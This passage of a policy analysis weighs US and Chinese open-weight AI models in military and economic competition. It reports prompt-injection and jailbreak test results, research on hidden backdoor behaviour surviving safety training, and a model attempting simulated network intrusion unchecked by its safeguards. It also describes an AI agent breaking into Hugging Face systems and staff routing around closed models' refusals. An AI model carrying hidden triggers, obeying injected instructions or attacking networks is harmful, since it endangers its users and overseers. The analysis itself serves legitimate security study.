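### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

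A different law restricts the Pentagon's dealings with companies on its list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon greatly expanded the list in June 2026 and added Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Alibaba has sued over its inclusion, according to Federal News Network's *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect*. Since 30 June 2026 the law has barred the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027 it will also bar the Pentagon from buying their goods, services and technology through other suppliers. Contractors who need more time can apply for a waiver, but they must give a compelling reason and a plan for phasing out the products.

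A ban on contracts has little effect on a model that is free to download. Airbnb told the House investigators that it ran customised Qwen models in the United States and had not paid a Chinese developer or made a commercial agreement with one. The Pentagon could likewise use Qwen without signing a contract with Alibaba. The 2027 rule might cover a product that contains Qwen, depending on whether a downloaded model counts as technology that the Pentagon has bought indirectly.

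Alibaba's inclusion also brings it under the weaker rule in section 1532, but that rule would cover it anyway because it is based in China.

### Chinese rules and Chinese doubts

The documented Chinese limits on foreign models are less formal. McFaul and Bresnick found that many PLA notices require domestic technology. Cheung and Lau write that Chinese commentary presents DeepSeek's success as an achievement in "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology. One of the biggest PLA contracts for DeepSeek-based tools went to a company that advertises its domestically made core components.

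Under a Chinese technical standard of February 2024, companies building public chatbots on someone else's model were to use one registered with the authorities. The standard favoured Chinese models in practice, but it did not apply to the military. China's Announcement No. 48 covers technology leaving the country, not foreign models entering it. Neither measure is a counterpart to section 1532, which names a foreign developer and requires the military to remove that developer's AI.

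The PLA prefers domestic technology but does not always use it. The laboratory that asked for DeepSeek-70B also wanted 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the past two years in which academics at military-linked universities cited Nvidia's A100, compared with 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. Military researchers seem willing to use American technology when it is clearly better and they can control it.

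Some Chinese military analysts don't fully trust Chinese open models either. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defence Academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. The smaller V3 sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other analysts feared that openness could expose code, leak data or help an enemy manipulate the system. An enemy can download the same weights and look for inputs that make the model fail. The United States could do this with a DeepSeek model that the PLA uses, and China could do it with an American open model.

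### Why inspecting the weights doesn't settle the matter

An engineer who has downloaded a model can look at every number in it, but this may not reveal what its creator has hidden, because the model's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers acting together. Researchers can connect some patterns of internal activity with particular ideas or behaviours. They cannot yet read a large model the way a programmer reads a short program, so they cannot show that it will never do a certain thing.

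A military can't rule out bad behaviour in a rival's model by testing it. If testers try *n* inputs chosen at random from some collection and see no bad behaviour, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3/*n* of the inputs in that collection. After a million clean tests, the limit is three in a million. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't apply to kinds of input the testers never tried. With K3's vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are around 10⁵² possible inputs of only ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to test.

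A civilian company can often live with this uncertainty. If its chatbot gives a strange answer once in a million conversations, the result is a customer complaint. A military's opponent, however, benefits from a failure at the right moment and may also have trained the model. A behaviour that appeared only in a crisis could therefore matter a great deal.

The joint House report similarly warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. This is a reason for caution but not evidence that a particular model contains anything hidden. The same uncertainty applies to American models, although the Pentagon can question an American developer, inspect its training records and sue it.

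The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese systems can be dangerous without deliberate sabotage. In a report on seven Chinese developers, it says that widespread use of their models embeds Communist Party ideology and security weaknesses in foreign systems. It adds that these weaknesses give Chinese intelligence more to attack "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Unlike hidden behaviour, such weaknesses can show up in tests.

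### What American government tests found

The main American government tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions inserted into their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

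These two results matter to a military in different ways. An agent that follows instructions planted in an email or a web page endangers its user, because an enemy could turn it against them, whereas a model that helps with malicious requests mainly endangers other people. A military that wanted help with a cyberattack might even prefer such a model, and could remove the safeguards from a stricter one.

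Chinese models also differ from one another. In 2026, CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But GLM-5.2 appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. So vulnerability to these attacks doesn't seem unavoidable in Chinese models, and a result for DeepSeek in 2025 is weak evidence about a Zhipu model in 2026.

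In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3's ability to attack computer networks. In one test, a model had to break into a simulated company network and steal data through a long series of steps. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives the averages:

| Model | Average step reached |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
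| Leading American models | 28.5 |

K3 completed about 60% as many steps as the leading American models. This figure overstates its relative ability because the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had directed it and given it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

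The gap may have shrunk quickly. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI company reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. NIST called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

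#### Objections to the tests

CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and its statement on DeepSeek both reported scores and warned of risks to American national security. A sceptic could reasonably want a neutral tester. Britain's part in the K3 assessment helps a little, though Britain is an American ally. Outsiders can repeat many of the tests on open-weight models, which is harder with closed models because the provider can change them or withdraw access.

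Some programmers argued online that the British institute's cyber tests understate what unusual models can do, noting that K3 uses many tokens. If a test stops a model after a fixed number of tokens, a model that uses many may reach the limit before it finishes. K3's average of 17 steps would then be a lower limit on its ability, and an attacker with a large budget could let it run for longer.

Comparisons of safeguards can also mislead. People usually reach a closed American model through a service whose provider can add filters and watch for abuse. A downloaded model comes without these protections, though a company that uses K3 could add its own filters. CAISI notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks. For a military, the more relevant comparison would be between complete systems, each with the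 protections it would actually use.

### What retraining can remove

Retraining is good at changing behaviour that the trainer can see and measure. The joint House report puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of computing power. Retraining can also reduce political censorship. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 to answer questions that the original avoided. To do this, a developer collects questions that the model evades, trains the model on good answers to them and tests it on new questions. An American agency could do the same for questions about Taiwan, and could train an agent to ignore instructions hidden in documents it reads.

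Bad behaviour that the new owner doesn't know about is harder to remove, because training mainly corrects what the model does during training. Researchers at Anthropic reported in January 2024 that hidden behaviour they had built into test models could survive standard safety training, and that it was most persistent in the largest models. Their experiments don't show that any released model has such behaviour, but they do show that safety training doesn't reliably remove it.

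The amount of retraining probably has some effect on whether something hidden in the original model survives. Harvey's legal version of K3 uses an adapter, which leaves all the original weights in place. Cursor changed all of K2.5's weights and used far more computing power than Moonshot did. That much training could well disturb something hidden, but Cursor was training the model to write better code, and nobody could confirm that anything hidden was gone.

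A military can also limit what a model can do. It can run the model on an isolated network, as the PLA's May 2026 request required, so that the model can't send secrets out. It can also keep the model away from weapons and have people check its work. But isolation doesn't stop a model from giving bad advice, and the more of its work people have to check, the less time it saves. A Chinese model may therefore be acceptable to an American agency for translating public documents but not for choosing targets.

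### Which military is more constrained

American law restricts the Pentagon more than Meta's licence restricted the PLA. Meta could do little about ChatBIT beyond calling the use of its model unauthorised, but a Pentagon contractor that uses DeepSeek in its work risks losing its contracts.

A military loses less by prohibiting a rival's models if it has good substitutes, as the Pentagon does. In July 2026 the leading American models were slightly stronger than K3 overall and well ahead of it in the cyberattack test. American forces that avoid Chinese models therefore give up little or no general ability, though they may pay more. They could lose more when they need a model whose weights they can run and modify themselves, for example on a ship with poor communications, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But the Pentagon can pay an American laboratory to install a closed model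 on the Pentagon's equipment, which few other customers could afford.

The PLA can ignore licences, but this freedom is less useful than it was when Llama was a leading open model. It can download OpenAI's gpt-oss or Thinking Machines' Inkling, but Chinese laboratories offer stronger open models that already work well in Chinese and come from developers the government can influence. The American models that would help it most are closed, so ignoring a licence would not get it their weights. The PLA can still learn from their outputs, as Unit 96941 did with GPT-3.5.

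The Pentagon therefore has less legal freedom to use a rival's weights, but at present neither military loses much by avoiding them. The American restrictions would put the Pentagon at a disadvantage if a Chinese model were the best available for an important military task. The Secretary could then waive the restrictions for a mission-critical function, but he would still have to decide whether to trust the model.

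## When openness favours one side

The Pentagon and the PLA can both avoid using a rival's weights for now because each has good domestic models. That could change if one country fell far behind or its suppliers stopped publishing weights. The other advantages also depend on circumstances, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a single scale could measure a model's capability. The leading country's best model scores 100 and the follower's best scores 80. If the leader publishes a model that scores 95, the follower gains 15 points and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5. If the follower publishes its 80-point model instead, the leader's best laboratory gains nothing and the gap stays at 20.

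Other organisations in the leading country may still gain a lot. A hospital there that cannot send patients' records to an outside company might be running an old open-weight model that scores 55. Switching to the follower's release would raise that score to 80. Hospitals in the follower's country would gain nothing from the release if the creator had already installed the model for them. A release can therefore close the gap between two countries' hospitals while leaving the gap between their best laboratories unchanged.

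Most organisations don't need the best model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes businesses that use cheap models for summaries, data extraction and routine code, and save expensive ones for their hardest problems. One investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' queries.

The follower's release can also slow the leader down. Suppose the leader's laboratories would have reached 130 next year and the follower 110. If competition from the free model cuts the leader's revenue so much that it reaches only 120, the gap halves, although the follower learned nothing from the leader. Kotasthane and colleagues list undermining American laboratories' revenue among five motives for China's releases. Bostrom cites a growth model by Saint-Paul in which, for some parameter values only, giving innovations away slows overall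 progress because it crowds out a larger amount of commercial research.

### Commey's formula

Commey gives a formula for how much a release adds to what each actor can do. Without the release, an actor has to find a substitute. It might develop one, steal one, distil one, buy access through a reseller or wait for another laboratory to publish something similar. Commey assumes that it succeeds at a constant rate of λ per year. Its average wait is then 1/λ years, and the probability that it is still waiting at time *t* is e^(−λt). With the release, it has the model at once. So the release adds

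*q* · e^(−λt)

to the actor's expected capability at time *t*, where *q* is how useful the model is to that actor.

Commey's main example has two groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have a λ of 0.95, which means an average wait of about 13 months for a substitute. Defenders, such as the many maintainers of open-source software, have a λ of 0.70 and wait about 17 months. If the model is equally useful to both, the release adds 0.39 to the adversaries' expected capability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders'. The defenders gain more because they were less likely to have found a substitute by then.

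Other values reverse the order:

| Gain after one year | Adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Main rates, equal usefulness | 0.39 (λ = 0.95, *q* = 1) | 0.50 (λ = 0.70, *q* = 1) |
| Defenders find substitutes much faster | 0.82 (λ = 0.2, *q* = 1) | 0.22 (λ = 1.5, *q* = 1) |
| Model five times as useful to adversaries | 0.68 (λ = 2, *q* = 5) | 0.61 (λ = 0.5, *q* = 1) |

With the main rates, adversaries gain more than defenders after one year if the model is more than about 1.3 times as useful to them (e^0.25 ≈ 1.28), so a fivefold difference isn't necessary. After three years, the gains from the release shrink to 0.06 for adversaries and 0.12 for defenders, since both would probably have found a substitute anyway.

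The formula assumes that everyone can use the model as soon as it comes out. Commey also tried giving defenders and adversaries separate delays of up to nine months before they could use the model effectively, and compared publishing a model with safeguards at once with giving selected defenders an early copy. Although both groups received the published file at the same moment, publishing at once was better only when defenders put the model to use sooner than adversaries did.

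Commey chose these values for illustration, and the results depend heavily on them. Keeping the model under the creator's control was the best of four policies in 7.7% of the trials that used narrow ranges of values and 32.3% of those that used wide ranges. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting who will gain.

### Applying the formula to two countries

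Commey asks which policy is best for society as a whole, but someone comparing the United States and China also cares about their relative positions. Each country has both attackers and defenders. The United States may lose when Chinese military hackers gain, but it mostly doesn't lose when Chinese hospitals do.

A country's total gain is the sum of *q* · e^(−λt) over all its laboratories, companies and agencies. The creator's term is zero because it already has the model. For Kimi K3, Anthropic's term was also close to zero. A company that could buy Claude gained a little, mostly from a lower price, and one that needed to keep its data on its own machines gained more.

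Commey also assumes that each actor searches for a substitute independently of the others. This fits poorly when two countries are watching the same few laboratories. When Moonshot published K3, everyone waiting for such a model got it on the same day, and a Chinese ban on releases would make them all wait longer.

How much a country loses when its rival gains an ability depends on whether it can respond. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on whether outsiders would have made the discovery anyway and whether an adequate defence is possible. In computer security, disclosing a flaw often helps defenders, but they warn that one can't assume the same of AI research. One reason is that a published flaw is worth much less to attackers once the software company fixes it, but nobody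 can fix a published model in this way, and it can go on finding new flaws. If both countries have such a model, the one that repairs its software faster has the advantage, whichever of them published it.

### Conditions that decide who gains

#### Who is ahead

The further a released model is ahead of the best model a developer can already use, the more it helps that developer. Frontier releases therefore tend to help followers, whose own releases add little for developers at the frontier.

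No single number shows who is ahead. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that K3 displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a popular front-end coding leaderboard within a day, although Fable 5 scored higher on Artificial Analysis's general index. Estimates of the gap also vary widely. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. The Jamestown Foundation reports that leading Chinese AI founders think their shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind. The institute tested finished models in one field, while the founders may have been thinking about what they could train next. A country that leads overall can still learn from a rival's release in a field where the rival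 is better.

#### Who has a substitute

American companies can buy closed models that are stronger than any open one, but open models can still be useful to them for work that closed models' safeguards block. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with closed frontier models, but the providers' safeguards rejected requests that contained real attack commands. Commey reports that staff finished the analysis with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

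A substitute for open weights can also become unavailable. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationalities in real time. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that companies anywhere could download. Customers who had considered Claude a reliable alternative to open weights now had a reason to doubt it.

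#### Who has more chips and skilled staff

Bostrom expected free software to have some equalising effect, but only among people with the hardware and skill to use it. He also noted that open-source software may help technically sophisticated users more than commercial software does. Companies do original research partly to build what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use other people's discoveries. Cursor, whose Composer 2.5 matched Moonshot's own next model in coding, had already trained several models. If training models builds this capacity, a country that stopped training its own and relied on foreign releases would slowly get worse at using them.

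This favours the United States, although a release may add less per chip there because good models are already available. Extra chips don't help an organisation that needs only one copy of a small model.

#### Who may use the model

A country's own laws can take away its advantage. Section 1532 keeps DeepSeek's models out of the Pentagon, and wider restrictions may follow. By September, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Such an order would probably drive K3 off most American clouds, while hosts elsewhere could keep offering it. The United States would then lose much of the benefit of having more chips.

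Legal limits work much better on large, regulated companies than on people with a copy of a model on a private server. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers publish a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. According to Just Security, export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

#### Who puts the model to use sooner

Bostrom thought that whoever gets an idea first may have a temporary monopoly even if nothing is secret, because copying takes time. Someone who knows before others that a new technology works could also make money by trading on that knowledge.

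Commey has a formula for the chance that a head start succeeds. If a group puts a model to use at a rate of μ per year, its opponent finds a substitute at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that the group finishes before its opponent has any version of the model is

μ / (μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With Commey's illustrative rates (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95), a one-year head start would succeed about 70% of the time. An eleven-day head start, the gap between K3's launch and the release of its weights, would succeed only about 7% of the time.

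Getting a model is often a small part of the work. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, divide the cost of repairing software into stages, including finding possible flaws, checking them, and preparing, reviewing and releasing the fixes. They argue that AI makes finding possible flaws much cheaper, so the shortage becomes one of people to check and repair them. Suppose a model finds 1,000 possible flaws for $20 each. An engineer spends two hours checking each one, at $100 an hour, and 200 turn out to be real. Each real flaw then takes 20 hours to fix and release at the same rate. The total is $620,000, or $3,100 per fix. The model accounts for $20,000 of that, so using a free one would save about 3%.

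Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. It could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview on this scale because it already had systems for testing, sorting and releasing fixes. Even if two countries got the weights of a model that finds flaws on the same day, a country with many organisations like Mozilla would gain more than a country with few.

Like the creator's own head start, faster adoption matters most when early use has lasting effects. If Chinese insurers start using a model six months before American ones, the Americans lose only six months of savings. But a six-month lead in cyberattacks could be long enough to steal secrets, and that theft can't be undone.

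#### Whether releases continue

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that countries come to depend on the next release, because a country that can't keep up drops out of the race. China might restrict some of those releases. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing is moving towards three tiers: free release for basic models, security reviews for frontier models, and domestic use only for the most sensitive ones. China's leader, Xi Jinping, encouraged open source at the World AI Conference in July, but in the same speech called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

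Under such a system, foreigners could go on receiving good models but not the ones that matter most for security. The power this gives China depends on how hard it is to switch to another supplier. Sharma considers the dependence shallow today because a ministry can retrain on an American model next quarter. The developers of South-East Asia's main regional models build on a mix of American and Chinese models to avoid relying on either country.

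### If an American laboratory published its best model

No leading American laboratory currently releases the weights of its best model, so this case is hypothetical. If OpenAI or Anthropic did, Chinese laboratories would gain a great deal, because they are behind, cannot officially buy Claude and have the staff to use the weights. They could retrain the model, or distil it using its full output probabilities, without needing false accounts. The PLA could also use it, regardless of the licence terms.

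Commey's formula can estimate how long the benefit would last. If Chinese laboratories would otherwise take 5.5 months on average to catch up, the middle of the British institute's range, their λ is about 2.2 per year. The release would then still add 34% of the model's usefulness after six months and 11% after a year. These figures are only a rough guide, because the institute measured cyber abilities alone, and Commey warns that a gap between release dates is not the same as the time an actor needs to find a substitute. But they suggest a large gain that would mostly disappear within a year, unless the Chinese laboratories used the time to make something lasting, such as better training data for their next models.

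American companies would gain too, because other laboratories could study the model and cloud companies could serve it on more chips than their Chinese competitors have. For anyone who thinks the lead matters, these gains would probably not make up for losing it, so the release would favour the rival. Bostrom's larger worry was that openness could make the race closer as laboratories approach very advanced AI, leading competitors to take more risks to finish first. Both countries could then be worse off, even though one had caught up.

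Thinking Machines' Inkling, a weaker American release, gave Chinese laboratories little they lacked, since several had better models, but it gave everyone else an alternative to Chinese weights. Webster observes that American companies keep even their trailing models closed. There are exceptions, such as Grok 2, but the general policy looks hard to justify on security grounds if Chinese laboratories already have something better.

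### When a Chinese laboratory publishes a near-frontier model

Moonshot's K3 is the obvious example of a near-frontier release from China. The right comparison for judging the release's effect is a world in which Moonshot sold K3 only as a closed service, not one in which K3 didn't exist. Chinese customers could have rented the closed service, but many American companies would have gone without K3 because they would not have sent their data to a Chinese company. American users may well have gained more from the release than Chinese users did.

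If Moonshot had kept K3 closed, many Chinese customers would have had to wait as well, because the company was short of capacity. The release let Chinese companies with their own chips run the model and other Chinese laboratories study it. American laboratories could study it too, but they had less to learn from it.

The main American losers are the companies that sell closed models. If they lose a little revenue, the country probably still benefits overall, because it keeps its lead at the frontier. If they lose so much that they have to delay their next models, the release favours China. Nobody has published a good estimate of the loss.

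Moonshot may not have given up much to achieve this. Sharma reports that Moonshot's revenue from paid access has tripled since K3 came out. This counts against the idea that a laboratory must sacrifice its own sales to damage a competitor's. It doesn't prove that openness increased revenue, because a much better model would probably have sold well anyway.

### When a state with few chips adopts an open model

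Countries that can't train a frontier model can buy access to American ones, but that access can end suddenly, as the events of June showed. Two days after the Commerce Department's order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen.

Few such governments could run K3, because a single copy needs at least eight of Nvidia's newest chips. The rest can use smaller models or rent computing power abroad. Sharma notes that African projects for "sovereign AI", which aim to give a country control over its own systems, rely heavily on American clouds and grants. If one of these projects runs a Chinese model on an American cloud, China may gain some influence, and the American company is paid for the computing power.

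In 2025 Malaysia announced a sovereign AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Malaysia could have kept DeepSeek's weights for ever, but it would still have needed Huawei for chips and repairs.

Ethiopia's experience with telephones suggests how such an arrangement might develop. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit to build a national network, without requiring it to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

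Open models are much easier to replace than a telephone network, but Chinese companies are trying to tie them to Chinese hardware. In August 2025 DeepSeek said it had designed a number format for the next generation of Chinese chips. When DeepSeek released a new model in the spring of 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had the model running on the first day. Sharma says moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, so the tie is weak for now.

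A state with few chips may gain more from an open-weight release, relative to what it had before, than the United States or China does. Its gain hardly changes the balance between those two powers, but where it and a hundred similar countries buy their chips, cloud services and later models could.

### Two assessments from September 2026

*China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. According to an earlier CSIS analysis, *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, the United States has invested enormous sums in frontier AI and is counting on it for economic growth, while China invests more narrowly in manufacturing and consumer products and uses open models to spread AI through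 its economy.

Which bet is better depends on which uses of AI are most valuable. If most of the value comes from routine work, cheap open models are enough, and a country gains by spreading them quickly. The investor's figure of 95% is a share of queries, not of value, so it can't establish that this is the case. If the hardest 5% includes designing new drugs or doing AI research, it could be worth more than all the rest. The country with the best closed models would then keep its advantage even if the whole world used Chinese weights for everything else. American companies are also free to use those weights, so the United States could benefit from both bets, provided its laboratories can still pay for the next frontier model.

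Sharma's September article in Lawfare focuses more on whose models other countries build on than on who has the best model. It starts from the same comparison with Huawei as the House Homeland Security Committee's November report. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, and the approved costs later rose to $4.98 billion. The committee's chairmen fear that Chinese models will spread in the same way because they are cheap and good enough, and that they will be just as hard to remove.

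Sharma thinks this comparison fails for the weights, which anyone can copy and keep, but holds for the chips, cloud services, training and loans that come with them. On this view, bans would target the wrong thing, and the United States should instead offer other countries good open models along with affordable computing power. The American evidence so far supports Sharma's distinction. Cursor built its best-known products on Kimi, yet within months it was training its own model from scratch. A ministry with a dozen engineers, whose chips and financing came from the same country as its model, would find it much harder to switch.
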